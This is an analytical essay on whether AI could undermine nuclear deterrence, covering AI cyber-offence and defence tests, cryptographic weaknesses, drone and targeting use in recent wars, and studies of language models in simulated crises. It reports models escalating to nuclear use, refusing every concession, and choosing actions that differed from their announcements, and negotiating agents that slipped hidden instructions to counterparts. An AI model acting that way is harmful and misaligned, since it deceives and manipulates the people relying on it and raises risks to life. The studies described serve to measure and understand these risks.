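To end nuclear deterrence, AI would have to provide either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. Fearon complains that people who argue it could do so often assume AI has whatever abilities their argument requires. He replies that if AI could do anything, racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He proposes instead that AI cannot break the laws of physics or predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. He also proposes that it cannot give reliable odds for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps when no similar attack has ever taken place.

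He then describes how the defender could respond. Decoys can multiply the number of targets. Keeping nuclear systems off outside networks and using printed tables of random codes can protect them from hackers. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow. Against good missile defences, a state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defence. A state could also hide small bombs in the enemy's cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in large quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

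Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon, arguing that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, however advanced. He also thinks AI may improve deception more than detection and so become a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

Fearon's argument is strong for a large nuclear power that has time to prepare. It is weaker for North Korea, his main example, because an attacker would have few targets to hit and the missile defence now under discussion might stop any missiles that survived. Fearon notes that North Korea could still bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. Hidden bombs are a poor substitute for submarines. They deter an attacker only if the attacker suspects they exist, thieves might find them, and their discovery could start the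 war they were meant to prevent. Using a coin toss to decide where a launcher goes next makes its movements harder to predict, but does not hide it from a satellite that can already see it.

He admits he has no answer if AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he suspects the country would then have several worse problems than nuclear weapons. Short of that, he expects AI to matter in wars over less vital territory, where nuclear threats deter less. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

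### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Nearly all of these defences take time, and people who doubt deterrence usually expect the leader to move too fast for them to be built. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find even today's quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and that the leader's interceptors could outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise believe that superintelligence could give a state complete dominance over its rivals, and that its approach could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike.

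The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* illustrates the worry with a counterfactual. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, it would have been tempted to attack before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack before the United States did. In fact, both sides had time to protect their forces. The post predicts that AI will take that time away.

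From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Even so, this large advantage against one kind of weapon never brought the United States close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden jump in AI could create a dangerous period. They think the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. A sudden improvement in analysing data that a state already collects would be especially worrying, because rivals might not know it had happened. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defence would be visible for years. Mobile launchers therefore look more exposed to a sudden advance in software than submarines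 do.

A leader would also have to order the attack. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a claim that nobody could test. This is a good reason to doubt that a leader would plan such a strike in peacetime, but it could weaken if leaders got used to AI systems being right about almost everything that could be checked.

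Patell and Guest also stress that a state would have to meet many technical conditions to reduce expected retaliation to an acceptable level, and they cite forthcoming work in which Coates finds success unlikely. That is the most reasonable reading of the present evidence for Russia and the United States, which have large and varied forces. It is less certain for smaller arsenals, or if decades of military research come to take only a few years.

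Deterrence could survive and still become more dangerous. A state that feared for its forces might build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, or let junior officers decide when to fire. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are confident in their second strike to be more careful about bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Fear of a disarming strike might also prompt a preventive attack on the country leading in AI, even if such a strike was never possible.

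### Mass-destruction weapons in many hands

Fearon thinks the greater danger is that AI will give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction. If AI let anyone design, build and release a deadly infectious germ, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He worries less about governments, because they fear retaliation and have to keep a germ from infecting their own people. Terrorist groups have so far struggled to make and deliver such weapons on a large scale, but a germ that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty. AI might also make radiological or even nuclear weapons easier to obtain, and improve propaganda that destroys the trust a society needs to deal with such threats.

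The United States and China might cooperate against this danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Fearon expects such cooperation to be very difficult, because the same AI has so many valuable uses. A government ahead in AI might develop vaccines sooner than others, but if it couldn't identify the attacker, it would have nobody to threaten with its nuclear weapons.

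## Tests of AI as a builder of attack and defence tools

Drexler's first premise, that AI speeds up the making of every tool, was hard to test in 1986, when EURISKO was one of very few programs that had designed anything new. Researchers can now give an AI system an engineering problem and compare its work with an expert's. The best evidence comes from AI research and computer security, where the product is software and does not have to be manufactured. Researchers can also use computer security to test the second premise, because the same models can look for flaws on behalf of attackers and defenders.

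### Choosing experiments

AI research involves many experiments on expensive chips, and a good researcher wastes few of those experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments. It set eight research problems with no published solutions, on topics such as selecting training data, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so a model couldn't score well just by programming well. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules with the same AI coder. At least two tried each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

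The main measure, the "compute multiplier", is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay. The comparison favoured the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged up to six runs per problem for each model but took only the best human attempt.

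Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. These rates are compatible because steady gains in score can produce exponential gains in speed. If each doubling of computing time adds ten points to an expert's score, a model that is always ten points ahead of the expert reaches any given score in half the computing time, and a model 20 points ahead reaches it in a quarter. The three-month figure is therefore relevant to how soon a laboratory gets a given result, and much less to whether it can get results that nobody else can.

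The problems were also tidier than real research, because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the experts used for comparison had seen the scoring. Models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, experts first measured how much the result varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

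None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. The lack of new components may therefore not be a limit specific to AI, since forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent much.

TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for random guessing. *rTaste* (2026) had models propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

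So current models are better at reaching a goal than at choosing one. This limitation matters less for Drexler's argument than for science, because militaries often know what they want, such as a quieter submarine or a way into a particular network.

### AI that helps to build better AI

Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, already do a large amount of the research and development inside the leading AI laboratories. The problems in TasteVal come from the same kind of work. Together, the reports and TasteVal support the second half of Drexler's first premise, that AI helps to build better AI, which lacked such support in the 1980s.

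Agents that can do much of the work are still a long way from doing all of it. Suppose agents finish half of the tasks researchers give them. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, agents working alone would finish about one project in 32. If a person caught and corrected the failures, as Lenat did for EURISKO, the same agents could still save a great deal of time.

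To see what would happen if the three-month trend held at a laboratory's full scale, Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, a published model of how AI might speed up its own development. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would make progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because laboratories run far larger experiments than theirs, and many at the same time.

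### Finding flaws and repairing them

In August 2025 the Pentagon agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered programs that had to find and repair flaws, without human help, in widely used open-source software (software whose code anyone can read). By DARPA's count, the programs together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software, and wrote repairs for 11 of those. The average task cost about $152, and the average repair took 45 minutes.

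At that price, a million dollars pays for more than 6,500 tasks, so small companies and criminals can afford this kind of search. The contest rewarded repairs, so it mainly measured defensive use. But DARPA had the finalists release their programs to the public, and an attacker can use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

The programs repaired 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found and 61 per cent of the real ones. The gap between finding and fixing has since become a practical problem. In February 2026, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by late May a later model, Claude Mythos Preview,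 had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which Anthropic estimated to be of high or critical severity.

Many of these candidates may turn out to be harmless. Anthropic (2026) defines a "candidate" on its public dashboard as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. Outside security firms help to check the candidates and then privately notify the software's maintainers, giving them time to write a fix. Even at one hour each, checking 23,019 candidates would take one person more than eleven working years. Ticong reports that Anthropic believes checking, disclosure and patching have become the bottleneck. This corresponds to the case in the flaw-finding model described earlier where better search helps attackers because defenders install too few fixes in time.

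OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, is more hopeful about the near future. It predicts that AI-assisted attacks will become far more widespread within months, but argues that defenders have limited time to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. Old software has a finite number of flaws, so a large one-off effort to fix them could do lasting good, provided programmers do not add new ones as quickly.

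### How well AI attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured their ability to attack computer systems for several years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best models completed about one in ten apprentice-level security tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience.

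Single tasks are easier than a whole intrusion, in which an attacker has to take many steps in the right order. In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network with 32 steps from the starting point to full control. The institute estimated that a skilled person would need 20 hours to complete them. The model was the first to complete the whole sequence, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt.

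Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent. At a rate of three in ten, an attacker who can keep trying would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and against an alert defender the first failure may reveal the whole operation. Newer models are stronger, so the April result is better read as a minimum for AI's skill than as a measure of what a well-guarded network can withstand.

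There was some warning of this progress. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, points to an early 2025 forecast in which researchers expected the best score on a standard software engineering test to rise from roughly 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 per cent, and Mythos later scored 93 per cent. If skill at attack follows similar trends, defenders can plan for it, but they can't use a trend in test scores to predict when a model will go from finishing most of an intrusion to finishing all of it.

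### Proving that a flaw is absent

A defender who searches for flaws cannot be sure that the attacker will not find another. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. In formal verification, programmers state exactly what a program must never do, then prove that it never does so, in steps that a computer checks. This used to take so much work that few attempted it. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

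Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI could make such proofs cheap enough to end the race to patch, because it can automate the hardest and slowest parts of the work. Its evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems have helped to solve long-standing problems and have translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into a form that a computer can check. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is good. A proof covers every input within its scope, including those that neither side has thought of, and reading it does not help an attacker break the property it covers. If such proofs become cheap, AI will have built a tool that favours defence.

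A proof covers only the property it states, though. A proof that no input up to a certain size can make a program crash with a memory error gives no protection against a stolen password, a faulty chip or an employee who lets an attacker in. Someone also has to choose the right property to prove, and much of the software that hospitals, banks and armies run is old and has no precise description of what it should do.

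### The weaknesses in encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key, and it protects most of what people send over the internet. Each public-key method relies on a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve in practice, but nobody has proved that these problems are hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, September 2026) warned that these assumptions of hardness were shaky and that AI-powered mathematics might break them.

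By then, American officials were already discussing the matter in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough compute.

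Anthropic had also published a separate result on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind many of the newer "post-quantum" methods. Cryptographers designed those methods to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break most of today's public-key encryption. Many people confused this result with the secret findings. The published attack would require a quantum computer of what the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser called "astronomical proportions", and the companies say the secret findings don't affect the post-quantum standards.

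Defenders could use the secret findings straight away, because replacement encryption already existed. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. An order signed in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

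Repairing a program protects everything it does afterwards, but new encryption does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied, which gives the attacker an advantage. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some secrets will leak if the years they must stay secret, plus the years until the new encryption is in place, exceed the years until an attack exists. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for 15 years and switching to new encryption will take eight. An attack that arrives at any time in the next 23 years will expose something. Switching within one year would shorten that period to 16 years.

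It was difficult to keep the affected methods secret while defending against attacks, because the government had to tell a very large number of people what to replace, and attackers could read the same notice. In the blog post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, points out that neither the companies nor the civilian standards agency named the methods. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known encryption library, nevertheless inferred a likely candidate from the NSA's list of methods to remove from its networks. His inference may be wrong, but if it is right, the secrecy has probably hindered honest engineers more than it has hindered a capable foreign intelligence service.

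### Whether to stop looking

VandeHei writes that the American government also asked the laboratories to pause this line of research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. The rules under discussion would require security clearances and let the NSA see any findings first. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports of a pause request. However, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

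Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but large technology companies and independent experts also think research controls would hurt national security (Geller 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

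The disagreement depends largely on how a rival would get the same result. An American pause would delay defenders without helping them if China's researchers would soon find the weaknesses themselves, but it would leave less to steal if they could get them only by theft. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too and supports Goldwasser's position. The officials' worry is still reasonable, because stealing a result takes much less mathematical skill than finding it.

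The value of this research also depends on which encryption the researchers attack. Once they have found enough to justify replacing an old method, further work on breaking it adds little to anyone's defence, while a complete attack would be very valuable to a spy. Work on breaking the new methods is much more useful to defenders, because a weakness is far easier to deal with if it is found before the whole world has adopted the method. A pause only on completing attacks against old methods would therefore be easier to justify than a pause on all cryptographic research.

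The NSA protects American government networks and breaks foreign codes, so seeing new weaknesses first would help it do both. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these particular weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. In Drexler's second premise, aggressors and defenders are different parties, but here a single agency could act as either, using the same mathematics.

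### From software to cities and bodies

The offensive and defensive results can't be compared to show which side is ahead, because the tests measured different things. DARPA counted repaired flaws in open-source programs, the AI Security Institute counted steps through a simulated network, and Anthropic counted possible flaws. None of these tests measured attackers and defenders reacting to each other. A defender who repairs 80 per cent of the flaws found in one place does not necessarily stop 80 per cent of intrusions elsewhere.

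Breaking into a network is also only a first step toward military success. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. To gain anything lasting from such an attack, an army has to be ready to act before the power returns.

Physical defence also works differently from software defence. Once someone has written a repair for a program, copying it to a million computers costs almost nothing, and the hard part is persuading people to install it. Proofs about software can't strengthen the walls of a power station, and a city that wants protection from a million drones needs enough interceptors to stop them, which factories have to build one by one.

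Human bodies are even harder to protect, because nobody can rewrite them, and even a good vaccine has to go through trials. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The American regulator authorised it that December, after eleven months of testing and preparation for manufacture, and most of the world's people waited longer for a dose. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most those two days, unless it had also shortened the trials or sped up manufacturing.

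## AI in simulated crises and in recent wars

Drexler expected AI to serve as a strategist and a fighter as well as a designer. Researchers have tested AI as a strategist by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of states in simulated crises. Evidence about its use in fighting comes from Ukraine and Iran, where armies have used AI to steer drones and pick targets.

### Language models in charge of states

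*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which language models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios, one of which began without conflict. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

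In the scenario without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model significantly reduced tensions during a run, and the nations kept building up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attack 7 per cent of the time. It once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete, but the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that escalation depends heavily on how developers train a model.

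In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

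| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentage is based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides of its one game against itself. Gemini's 7 per cent comes from a single deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent comes from two cases, and in both an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

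No model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing badly, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up. Nuclear threats usually failed to deter opponents, which de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear move of any kind.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenario may explain part of the change.

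In his open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had the larger share of nuclear power, 57 per cent to 43, but lost every time because its opponents learned that it would hold back. This is a small sample from an artificial game, but it illustrates how the strongest state could fail to rule if it were unwilling to use a decisive advantage.

### Later tests

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. It used 151 expert-written scenarios involving real states. The researchers asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, mostly threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation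 more often than any other model.

These rates are per answer, while Payne's are per game, which partly explains why they look much lower. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose a nuclear option in 8 per cent of independent decisions would do so at least once in 16 turns about 74 per cent of the time, and at 23 per cent it would do so 98 per cent of the time. This could account for much of the difference in threats. It does not fully account for the difference in use, since 1.9 per cent per decision comes to only 26 per cent per game, far below the 64 to 86 per cent that Payne found. The rest is probably because Payne's models faced an opponent that retaliated, in a game that one side had to win.

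The models' advice was also inconsistent in the larger test. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An earlier study described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States. A government could ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which would make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better.

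### Games without stakes

One objection is that nobody dies in these games, so a model may treat a nuclear launch as just another move. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) offers some support for this. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in a board game. The prompt also told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so by launching they were partly following instructions.

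However, Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, and the models escalated anyway. Rivera's team notes that human wargame players tend to be more cautious than the models were, though the players risk nothing either. A model that advised a president in a real crisis would still have nothing to lose. The important question is whether it would answer differently if it took the danger to be real. None of these experiments can settle that, because a model may recognise a test even when the prompt describes the situation as real.

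Of these scenarios, Touchent's also comes closest to a decisive strategic advantage, because only one side has nuclear weapons and the other cannot retaliate. In one version, the nuclear-armed side is far ahead and will win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. But when launching was the only way to win, Opus launched in 90 per cent of English runs.

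The language of the prompt affected how often some models launched. When it was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. In Japanese, it often raised moral concerns that the prompt did not mention. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese.

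An AI's tendency to escalate is not a fixed property, since it changes this much with the wording. Rivera's team says that different instructions or further training could have made its agents more or less escalatory. A government could probably get a more cautious adviser than these agents, or an aggressive one, depending on what it wanted, so the experiments are consistent with Drexler's second premise on this point.

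### AI as a mediator

AI could also help rivals reach an agreement, which is part of the case that it could stabilise peace. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statements that did best in a simulated vote, the members criticised them, and the system produced a revised version.

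The more than 5,000 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority objections while still reflecting the majority view. A 56 per cent preference is a modest advantage, but a machine can mediate thousands of groups at once.

In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT tested AI agents as negotiators in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. People from many countries wrote instructions for the agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, and some agents used tricks such as slipping hidden instructions to the other side. AI that helps two parties agree can therefore also help one of them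 exploit the other.

Mediation between states is harder than either task. The British volunteers lived under the same laws and gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. States at war often understand each other's positions but can't make peace because neither trusts the other to keep its promises. A better-written statement does little to build that trust. It would help more in disputes where each side has misread what the other wants, or where dozens of governments have to agree on one text.

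Jensen's test offers a little evidence on how models approach agreements about weapons. In its 25 arms-control scenarios, a model must advise a state whether to cooperate. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 10 gave significantly different answers on arms control, compared with 27 on escalation in crises. Part of this gap arises because the test had three times as many crisis scenarios and could detect smaller differences in them. Payne's games don't show that models can't compromise at all, because his models were playing to win when they refused every concession. Tessler's system, by contrast, had the job of finding words that a whole group could accept.

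### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of AI that helps to steer weapons. Both armies rely on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into a target by watching live video. Jamming can cut the radio link, most often near the target, where the drone flies low. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and an onboard computer then steers the drone by tracking the target's image for the last few hundred metres.

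In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent an army uses about seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent fewer than two. Guidance therefore lowers the cost per hit as long as a guided drone costs less than five times as much as an ordinary one, or less than $2,500 if an ordinary drone costs $500. Bondar's figures come largely from people who build or use the systems, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target.

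Most of this gain comes from defeating one countermeasure, jamming. Both armies also found a way around jamming without AI, using drones that trail a thin optical fibre and so have no radio link to jam. AI guidance does not help a drone through a net stretched over a road, and smoke or a decoy can mislead the guidance. An army that relied on jamming therefore loses much of its protection when its enemy adopts AI guidance, while an army with nets, guns and interceptor drones loses less.

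AI guidance also spread slowly at first. Bondar counted about 10,000 drones with AI guidance among the nearly two million Ukraine made in 2024, or one in 200. According to the Institute for the Study of War, which maps the front, Russia took a little over 4,000 square kilometres that year and somewhat more in 2025, each less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory.

These figures don't suggest that either side gained ground because of AI. They fit better with the view that cheap drones in general favour the defender, since troops and vehicles moving in the open are easy to see and hit. Pruet and colleagues cite the war as evidence against old assumptions about how well large weapons survive. If drones do favour the defender, better guidance might have made the front even harder to move, because both armies have it.

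### Targeting in the war with Iran

In 2026, American military operations used AI more to choose targets than to steer weapons. Lyngaas reports in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the American military used AI more in the war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. Software from contractors such as Palantir combined satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, and tools including Anthropic's Claude searched the data for possible targets. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that the military was still using Claude despite a government-wide ban that followed a dispute with Anthropic.

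Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about one every 86 seconds. If the software produced fewer than 1,000 coordinates, some targets must have come from other sources, and AI would not account for the whole pace of the campaign.

One American missile struck an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Critics blamed AI, but former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Both explanations may be partly right, because people have to keep the records current, but software that produces coordinates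 faster also lets errors in those records lead to strikes sooner.

Checking at this speed is feasible in principle. If one person needed ten minutes to check a target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or about seven people working continuously for a day. Finding people who know how to do the checking is harder. The Decoder reports that retired general John Shanahan said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

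The American accounts credit AI with speed but not with any gain in territory. The United States was also far stronger than Iran before it used any AI model to search for targets. A war between such unequal sides can't show what AI would add in a war between equals, just as colonial wars misled European armies about the machine gun.

Weaker parties can use similar tools to watch the stronger one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm, Jing'an, said it had used ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military movements around the start of February. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications but still worried about them. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces because of "patterns in the way we do operations".

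### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN revealed an error that could have led to a much larger war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

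Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes their article at length on what followed. The military planned to intercept the ship, and armed personnel were preparing to board it, with aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and called off the mission when they found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

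The plan was only to board the ship, but an armed boarding could have led to fighting. One source said the report was "entirely false" and judged that it had "almost started a war". The whole account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and that the American command for the region did not immediately comment.

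Even a very accurate tool will produce many false alarms if it searches for something rare. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and a chatbot judges 99 per cent of cargoes correctly. Among 10,000 ships, it will flag about ten that carry nuclear parts and about 100 that don't, so more than nine in ten flagged ships carry none. An analyst who knows only that the tool is 99 per cent accurate may conclude that a flagged ship almost certainly carries them.

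Research from the Wharton business school also found that users of language models spent less and less time examining the answers, and relied on them even when they knew they were wrong (Defense One, 2026). The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Rivera's team had warned in 2024 that officials might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. The near-miss fits that warning better than it fits the simulated crises, because the chatbot got a fact wrong and people drew the aggressive conclusion themselves, without the chatbot recommending force.

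Human review stopped the operation, but only very late. Nobody outside the military knows how many other reports went through without review.

### Why armies may gain less than the technology allows

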